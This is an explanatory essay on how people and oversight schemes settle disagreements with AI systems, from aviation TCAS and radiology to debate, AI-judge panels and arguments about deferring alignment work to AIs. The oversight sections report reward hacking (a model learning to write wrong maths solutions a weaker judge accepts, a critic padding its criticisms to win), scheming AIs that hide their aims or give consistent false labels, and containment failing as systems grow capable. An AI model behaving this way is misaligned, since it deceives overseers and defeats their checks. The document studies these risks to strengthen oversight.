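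A fixed rule suits this problem partly because the pilots have only seconds to act and two crews have to coordinate. If each crew used its own judgement and independently followed TCAS in 90% of conflicts, both would follow it in only 81%, and exactly one would follow it in 18%, which is what happened at Überlingen. TCAS also has better information than the controller, whose radar updates more slowly and who may not know the pilots' TCAS instructions. Its task is narrow, its record is good, and an unnecessary climb is usually far less harmful than a collision.

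Dr Parker's disagreement with PE-TER has few of these features. She may have time to ask what the system missed, no other doctor has to make a matching choice at the same time, and the right treatment depends on what the patient wants. Developers also replace many AI systems every few months, so a rule that suited one version may not suit the next.

An overseer can decide some of her responses in advance without promising to accept every answer. A hospital might require a second reading of the scan within an hour whenever an AI reports a possible brain bleed. The radiologist could remain confident that there was no bleed, but she couldn't ignore the warning. This rule prevents the worst kind of dismissal but leads to some unnecessary readings.

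Even the aviation rule leaves the final decision to a person. *Operation of ACAS Equipment*, part of ICAO's strengthened procedures, preserves pilots' right to use their "best judgement and full authority" to avoid a collision. The BFU had criticised similar wording in the older rules, because TCAS can coordinate two aircraft only if both crews obey it. This right is compatible with the rule if pilots use it only in emergencies when obeying TCAS would be dangerous, but the rule achieves nothing if they use the right whenever they trust the controller more than TCAS.

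### How courts and regulators tilt the choice

An overseer may also have to think about who will blame her. The FAA warns that pilots may hesitate to follow TCAS because they fear the agency will question them later. The threat of a lawsuit can make doctors more likely to follow the AI.

*Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes experiments with mock juries by Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues. Jurors sided with the patient 72.9% of the time when a radiologist missed a brain bleed that an AI had flagged, and 78.7% of the time when a radiologist missed a lung cancer that the AI had flagged. Both rates were higher than when the AI had agreed with the radiologist.

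An AI's warning is relevant to whether a doctor was careless, but how relevant depends on how often such warnings are false. In simulated trials, fewer jurors ruled against a radiologist when they knew the AI's error rate, though there are few real precedents. Real juries also see a biased sample of disagreements, because a doctor who correctly overrules a false alarm harms nobody and isn't sued.

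Even so, fear of a lawsuit could change a doctor's threshold without changing her beliefs. Suppose that for the patient, a missed disease is ten times as bad as an unnecessary scan, so the doctor should order a scan when the probability of disease is above 1/11, or about 9%. If missing something that the AI flagged would be 40 times as bad for the doctor as an unnecessary scan, she will be tempted to order one above 1/41, or about 2%. At 5%, she would order a scan that the patient doesn't need. When the AI finds nothing, she may skip a scan that the patient does need if the AI's agreement would protect her in court.

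Bettelheim reports that double-checking the AI's results could reduce doctors' legal risk. The American Medical Association wants laws to shield doctors from liability when AI products harm patients. If such laws protected doctors who followed a bad recommendation, but not those who overruled the AI for good reasons, doctors would have even more incentive to follow the AI.

Patients' reactions may also discourage disagreement. *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors* (Tutella, 2026) reports on an experiment in which 135 adults had a therapy session with "Dr. Alex", a chatbot playing a human doctor, who offered them a second opinion from an AI assistant. When the assistant disagreed, participants saw more medical uncertainty and thought the doctor was lazier, at least if Dr. Alex had seemed human to them. The researchers suggest that doctors explain why the AI might have reached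 a different answer. Doctors who expect patients or juries to hold disagreements against them have a reason not to log those disagreements, so a hospital that wants doctors to log disagreements honestly may have to promise not to punish them for what they record.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that overseers of high-risk systems be able to reject an output and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. It has no matching provision about dismissing outputs too readily.

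Article 14 does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the AI Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then will generally be exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The regulation also weakened a duty to train staff. Organizations that provide or use AI previously had to ensure that their staff understood it well enough, and now must take measures to support that understanding.

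## How should scalable oversight use disagreement between people and AI?

When an overseer settles a dispute with an AI system, her decision often becomes training data. Developers reward a model for answers that a judge accepts, so the rule for settling disputes also affects what the model learns. Scalable oversight, which Google DeepMind calls amplified oversight, covers methods for supervising systems whose work people cannot easily check. These methods usually involve help from AI, and they need a way to handle disagreement between human and AI judges. The two simplest rules for doing this both have serious problems.

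### Whose label should win?

Suppose training always treats the human label as correct. A rater answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly and a model answers 95% correctly, with independent errors. They agree on 77% of the questions, so the model is rewarded 77% of the time. Another model that has learned to reproduce the rater's answers, including her mistakes, is rewarded every time. Training will favour the second model, although it is right only 80% of the time.

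Imperfect labels don't always do this much harm. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel and colleagues trained larger language models on labels from smaller ones. The larger models' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, passing their supervisors' 79.2%. They gained most on tasks where their mistakes had differed from their supervisors'. So a model can learn from a supervisor's correct labels without copying all the wrong ones. The danger is greater when a model keeps trying new answers and gets a reward for whatever the judge accepts.

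The same thing can happen if AI labels always override human labels. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems, using a weaker Gemini model's verdicts as the reward. The reward kept rising, but the share of correct solutions peaked at 72.6% and then fell, because the model was learning to write wrong solutions that the weaker model would accept. The researchers could detect this problem, called reward hacking, because they had an answer key that they kept out of the training. A developer without an answer key would have seen only the rising reward.

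### Sending doubtful cases to people

Jain and colleagues tried a rule between these extremes in their fact-checking study. The AI was more accurate than the human majority on the full set of 1,918 sentences (87.7% against 80.6%), but less accurate on the 280 where it was least confident, meaning that no more than 62% of its runs agreed on a label. The researchers used the human majority's label for those 280 and the AI's label for the rest, which raised accuracy to 89.3%.

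All of the gain comes from the 280 doubtful sentences. People got about 200 of them right and the AI about 169, so sending them to people removed roughly 30 of the AI's 236 errors. This worked because the AI's confidence was fairly well calibrated and the sentences that were hard for the AI were slightly easier for people. The 89.3% may be slightly too high, since the researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they scored, but other thresholds below 74% would also have beaten the AI alone.

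A bigger limitation is that about 125 of the AI's 236 errors were in sentences above the threshold, which no person would check. The method only catches mistakes that the AI is unsure about. It would also give little protection against an AI trying to mislead its overseers, since such an AI could give the same false label in every run.

### Evidence without a verdict

People who judge the AI's doubtful cases might still benefit from its help, even though it is wrong on about 40% of them. Jain and colleagues compared nine kinds of help with no help at all, using a separate group of about 72 raters for each. The fact-checker's full output included its search results, quotations from the pages it had selected, its reasoning, its verdict and its confidence. Most groups saw only some of these. The table shows how often individual raters were right about the 280 doubtful sentences:

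| What raters saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than with no help |

Search results with quotations were the only kind of help that significantly improved overall accuracy, which reached 73.3%. The AI's reasoning and verdict helped more when the AI was right, but they also persuaded raters when it was wrong.

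These two effects nearly cancel on doubtful sentences. Raters who saw the reasoning and verdict gained about 15 percentage points when the AI was right. Suppose they lost 20 points when it was wrong. If the AI is right 60% of the time, the gain adds 9 points to their overall accuracy and the loss subtracts 8, for a net gain of about 1 point. If the AI were right 88% of the time, as it was on the full set, the same help would raise their accuracy by about 11 points. The best kind of help therefore depends on which cases people are judging. Jain and colleagues found that some of the more leading formats worked better than quotations on sentences where the AI was confident. But the AI alone was even more accurate on those sentences, so there was little reason to ask people.

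Quotations let the rater draw her own conclusion. They can help her even when the AI has drawn the wrong conclusion, because the page it found may contain the right answer.

The researchers then collected more ratings with search results and quotations, and took a majority vote. The majority was right on 84.5% of the doubtful sentences, which raised accuracy on the full set to 91.3%. This is a clear case of complementarity. But people from earlier rounds could take part again, so practice may explain some of the improvement over 89.3%.

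With practice, individual raters working without help were right on 82.7% of all the sentences in the next round, up from 75.1%. Sending them the doubtful cases was still more accurate, at 90.3%, than using either people or the AI alone. But quotations no longer made a significant difference on those cases, and showing raters the AI's full output, including its confidence, made them less accurate.

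Practised raters could probably find the relevant pages themselves, so they learned little from the quotations. The AI's verdict also deserved less weight as they improved. If a rater is right on 70% of doubtful sentences, and her errors are independent of the AI's, the AI is right in about 40% of their disagreements. If she improves to 80%, the AI is right in only 28% of them. If she keeps giving the verdict the same weight as she improves, she will fall further and further short of the accuracy she could achieve.

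### How critics and debate are supposed to work

In Jain and colleagues' study, one group saw the AI argue for both verdicts. This is a simple form of debate, a method that Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. In debate, two AI systems defend opposite answers and attack each other's arguments, and a judge who may know much less than either decides which is right. In a related method, an AI critic looks for flaws in an answer, and the overseer sees the answer and the criticism together.

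Supporters of debate hope that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. An overseer who spot-checks a long argument can miss its one false step, but a well-informed opponent can point to that step, so the overseer has to check only that one. An AI defending the truth is less likely to lose, because every step its opponent attacks should survive a check.

Debate works only if the opponent can find the flaw in an argument and the overseer can recognise it once she knows where to look. A dishonest debater might spread an error across so many steps that nobody can pinpoint it. A critic might also attack a sound step so persuasively that the overseer rejects a correct answer. If both debaters are copies of one model, they may share a blind spot, and the overseer could take the opponent's silence as a sign that the argument is sound.

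By 2024 the experimental results were mixed. Khan and colleagues found that debates between strong models helped weaker judges when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. Kenton and colleagues found that without a hidden text, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. The difference makes sense because debaters who have read the text can pass on facts as well as arguments. That year, OpenAI also tested CriticGPT, a model that looks for bugs in code. According to Jain and colleagues, it outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone.

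In Jain and colleagues' study, debate didn't make raters over-rely on the AI, but it also didn't help them when the AI was right. Raters in the debate group had to read twice as much text as those in any other group, and they may have ignored it. The researchers also hadn't trained their model to argue for both sides.

### Debate with human judges

More recent experiments with people are somewhat more encouraging. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics. In the main debate experiment, each person chose which of two statements they thought was true. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for one statement each, over three turns of up to 100 words, and the person chose again. By design, about half of the participants began with a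 false belief about the general topic, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed.

Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. People in another group questioned a single AI that argued for one of the statements, and that statement was false half the time. Their accuracy went from 51% to 49%. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found a similar contrast for claims about COVID-19: accuracy rose by 6.9% after a debate and fell by 1.3% after one-sided advice.

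Debate seems to have corrected some mistaken beliefs, but accuracy afterwards was still only 57.6%. The percentages imply that the debate group had 92 people, which is too few to rule out that they did no better than chance. They also had plenty of room to improve, since they started below 50%. When Carro and colleagues included other participants who had read the same kind of debate, accuracy afterwards was 61.3%. It was 75% among judgements made with at least 85% confidence, but these were only 28% of the total. An overseer could accept confident judgements and send the others to someone else.

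An AI that argues for the wrong answer half the time is also a weak baseline. Most real systems argue for the answer they have reached, which is usually right. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested this more realistic situation with 192 people. Each person answered four two-option questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They then discussed each question with an AI that they knew was right most of the time, and could change their answer. Half first read AI-written arguments for both options.

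The AI alone was right on 75% of the questions, and people who used it were right on 71%. Reading both arguments did not significantly improve people's overall accuracy, though in an exploratory analysis it made them more accurate on questions the AI got wrong. It also made them move less towards the AI's answer. Their odds that the answer was right rose about threefold on average, compared with about fivefold without the arguments. If you know nothing else, an AI that is right 75% of the time on two-option questions justifies roughly a threefold increase, so the arguments seem to have brought the average weight people gave its answers close to the right level. But people also need to give more weight to the AI's right answers than to its wrong ones, and the arguments did not clearly help with that.

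Recchia and colleagues also re-examined a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with an AI did better than either people or the AI alone. They concluded that the people probably knew some answers that the AI didn't. Much of the benefit could have come from people simply answering when they knew the answer and copying the AI when they didn't. This is a good strategy for now, but it will help less as AI systems come to know more of what people know. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a related 2025 study in which Engels and colleagues compared several oversight methods in games. Debate did best for a given gap in ability, but every method worked less well as the supervised system grew stronger.

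### Debate as training

Debate may be more useful for training models than for settling individual disputes. When Kenton and colleagues found that their model was learning to fool its judge, they added a critic that was rewarded for convincing the judge that a solution was wrong. They trained a single model in both roles. The judge stayed good at telling right solutions from wrong ones for much longer, and the model's accuracy stayed near its peak instead of falling. Peak accuracy also rose slightly, from 72.6% without the critic to 74.7% with it. Training with the true answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap.

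The critic could fool the judge too. In early trials, its criticisms became longer and longer until it won on almost every problem, including those with correct solutions. The researchers fixed this by limiting its criticisms to 150 words. They think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers add restrictions of this kind. The drawback of a word limit is that some real errors take more than 150 words to explain.

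No people acted as judges in this training, and human judges may have different weaknesses. The effect of debate also varies widely among AI judges. In tests by Carro and colleagues, debate raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as a judge from 84.8% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Developers should therefore test debate with the judge they plan to use.

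### When several AI raters agree

An overseer who can't settle a dispute herself might ask several AI systems to vote. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because they often make the same mistakes.

AI judges also tend to favour models that resemble them. Goel and colleagues asked nine AI judges to mark other models' answers without an answer key. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, the smaller Qwen model scored 41% and Llama scored 51%. All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes were more like their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. This could be because a judge that shares a model's misconception marks the resulting mistake as correct.

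Even the best available models share errors. Hossain and colleagues compared judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI that were each right 91–93% of the time, and found that they made the same errors 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Choosing models from different developers may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found more overlap in errors between models from the same developer, but among Hossain and colleagues' frontier judges the overlap was about the same within one company as between companies.

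Adding weaker models made the panel's errors more independent but did not always make the panel more accurate. On one set of questions, a mixed panel of 11 judges was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI judges alone. On another set, the mixed panel did better, at 71.3% compared with 68.0%. The weaker models were far less accurate than those three judges on the first set but only a little less on the second, which may explain the difference.

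A panel can even do worse than its best member. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families questions such as whether one sentence follows from another. The nine provided about as much information as two independent judges. On one set of 1,000 questions, the models' majority answer was right 77.7% of the time, while the best single model was right 84.2% of the time. "Right" means matching the majority answer of 100 people, so some of the models' errors may have been reasonable answers to ambiguous questions.

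A majority vote can overrule a model that has the correct answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, so on about 14% of the questions, the vote did not produce the correct answer even though at least one model had it. When models were wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. An overseer can't tell from the votes alone whether a lone dissenter is right, but she can treat the dissent as a reason to check.

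### What to check and when

The first step is to collect judgements before the judges see one another's answers. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, a majority vote of people's separate judgements after a debate was 62.5% accurate, and giving more weight to confident people raised accuracy to 65.3%. Letting groups of people discuss the debate did not improve individual accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

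Discussion between AI judges could reduce their accuracy. When panels of three copies of one model had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. The judge in the minority changed its answer 54% of the time, compared with 5% for judges in the majority. However, discussion improved the accuracy of panels of seven judges drawn from different models, from 58.3% to 64.3%. If a developer records the judges' separate answers before the discussion, it can compare them with the result to see whether the discussion helped.

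Scalable oversight also needs a rule for who decides each case. Jain and colleagues used the AI's confidence, which worked because people were better than the AI on cases where its confidence was low. Other systems' confidence may not predict their accuracy, as with GPT-5-mini on questions about deception. In that situation, a developer could sort cases by topic or type of claim and use a sample with known answers to measure how accurate people and the AI are on each. The developer should choose the rule using one sample and test it on another, which would have avoided the doubt about the 62% threshold.

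Most developers can afford expert checks on only a small share of cases, and disagreements are the best ones to check first. On another of Kohli's sets of 1,000 questions, the nine judges disagreed about 681, and the majority was wrong on about 251 of those. They were unanimous on the other 319 and wrong on 29. A check on a split verdict was therefore about four times as likely to find an error as a check on a unanimous one.

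But an overseer who checked only split verdicts would never find the 29 shared errors, or learn that about one unanimous verdict in 11 was wrong. If she also checked 100 randomly chosen unanimous verdicts, she would expect to find about nine errors. If she found none, she could be fairly confident that the true error rate was below 3%. Random checks would also help reveal errors like the 125 confident ones in the fact-checking study, and errors in cases where people and an AI agree.

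These measurements go out of date when the people or the system change. Suppose a new version of the fact-checker were right on 75% of the 280 doubtful sentences. Sending those sentences to people, who are right on 71.3% of them, would then add about 10 errors, whereas with the old version it removed about 30. A developer should therefore repeat the measurements after each new model and as raters gain experience.

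### The case for handing over work nobody can check

All of these checks need someone who can eventually tell which answer was right, and for some work there may be no such person. If an AI system proposes a plan for making its successor safe, people may not know whether the plan is sound until they have built the successor.

In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, Ryan Greenblatt argues that developers may have to hand over even this work. Under what Greenblatt calls full deference, AI systems would do virtually all the work of developing and aligning their successors, managing outside risks and making strategic decisions. As AI becomes more capable, developers who insist that humans make the decisions will find it harder to compete. Methods for containing an untrustworthy system will also stop working once it is capable enough. If developers are going to defer anyway,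 Greenblatt thinks they should do so when systems are only slightly more capable than the work requires, because weaker systems are easier to check and less likely to be hiding bad aims.

Greenblatt doesn't think the first systems would have to be perfect. If they were good enough, they would use their position to make their successors wiser and better aligned, and those successors would do the same. Systems with about the judgement of the best human safety researchers might be enough to start this process. Greenblatt is fairly confident that something like it is possible but says nobody knows how easy it would be to achieve. He guesses that, with a good start and about a month's lead over competitors, the systems would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks.

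That estimate depends on a large assumption. Greenblatt mostly sets aside scheming, in which an AI deliberately hides its aims and works against its overseers, and assumes that developers have dealt with it separately. He also assumes that they have solved other problems that would make behavioural tests very misleading. If there were a 20% chance that the chosen systems were scheming undetected, the overall chance of success would be only about 72%, even if everything went well in 90% of the other cases.

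Deferring could still be the best choice if the alternatives were worse. Suppose a developer has little time before a more reckless competitor builds something dangerous, and relying on human judgement until then has a 50% chance of ending well. Deferring with a 72% chance would be better, though that is still alarmingly low. Greenblatt regards deferring in a rush as hugely risky and would much prefer more time. The argument for deference is therefore weaker the more governments and companies can slow down.

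### Objections to handing it over

One objection is that systems could fail badly at this work even if none of them were scheming. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, points out that safety research includes many tasks with no clear standard of success, on which human judgement is systematically flawed. People could neither train AI systems reliably on such tasks nor catch their mistakes. The paper concludes that automated research could produce compelling but catastrophically misleading evidence that a dangerous system was safe.

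Shared errors would make this worse. Suppose a safety assessment relies on ten AI-written studies, each with a 30% chance of missing a certain danger. If their errors were independent, there would be almost no chance that all ten would miss it. If the errors all came from one shared assumption with a 30% chance of being wrong, the chance that all ten would miss it would be 30%, and their agreement would make the conclusion look much stronger than it was.

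Greenblatt makes a similar complaint about current systems in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. He writes that the apparent quality of AI outputs seems to be improving faster than their actual quality, especially on work that is hard to check. This is an impression from using the systems, so it is weaker evidence than a controlled test. But if it is right, people's growing satisfaction with AI-produced research is a poor guide to whether they should defer to it.

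An AI's honest mistakes may be harder to notice than laziness or cheating. An AI that cuts corners will often do so on easy tasks too, where people can catch it. But an AI that tries its best and isn't good enough at hard conceptual problems could do every easy task well and fail only on hard ones, where nobody can tell that it's wrong.

Greenblatt suggests that AI systems could combine several experts' ways of reasoning, since the experts disagree strongly about what to do. Wei Dai, who has written for many years about the philosophical problems of AI safety, objected that the experts don't do this themselves. Some help AI companies build advanced systems and others try to stop them, and each acts on their own view instead of a mixture of their peers' views. Wei Dai asked whether systems that learned from these experts would have the same bias, and suggested that companies would prefer systems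 that reasoned the way they did.

Greenblatt answered that he had already allowed for such biases and still thought the level of the best human experts would probably be enough. He agreed that the point about companies was fair. Wei Dai's objection suggests that if systems learn from people who lack good judgement about disagreement, developers can't expect the systems to acquire it by themselves. The objection doesn't show that combining views is a bad idea, since on the equal weight view, the experts should do much more of it.

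Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* lists three requirements for doing so. Developers must be able to evaluate the results, must either prevent scheming or get good work from systems that scheme, and must invest enough time and resources. Carlsmith thinks failure is plausible on each, but that people can do a lot to improve the odds.

### One task at a time

Developers could defer to AI systems on some tasks, keep others for people, and take a task back if the results were bad. Greenblatt expects this partial deference to become important well before full deference. For example, people might still make the main strategic decisions after AI systems have taken over most of the research.

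Task-by-task deference fits the evidence on track records better than full deference does, because an AI can be excellent at proofs and poor at judging which research is worth doing. It also limits the damage from a mistake. With full deference, the systems would decide which successors to build and how far to trust them, so an early error in judgement could affect everything that came later. If the systems had bad aims, people might no longer be able to stop them. Keeping some tasks for people would slow the work, since they would have to understand enough of what the AI had done to make their own decisions.

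Partial deference can also be more extensive than it looks. Suppose the head of a company decides whether to release a model, but AI systems have run the tests, chosen which results to report and written the summary. If she has no other source of information, she has deferred to them on almost everything that matters to the decision, even though she makes it herself. To keep real control, she needs some results that she or someone else has checked independently.

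Developers can also look for hard problems whose answers they already know. Greenblatt suggests giving AI systems questions that researchers have studied without publishing their conclusions, so the systems can't have learned the answers in training. A system that matched or improved on the researchers' conclusions would begin to build a track record on this kind of work. But people would still have to judge whether a different conclusion was an improvement or a mistake. A small test also would not show how thousands of copies would behave after working together for months.
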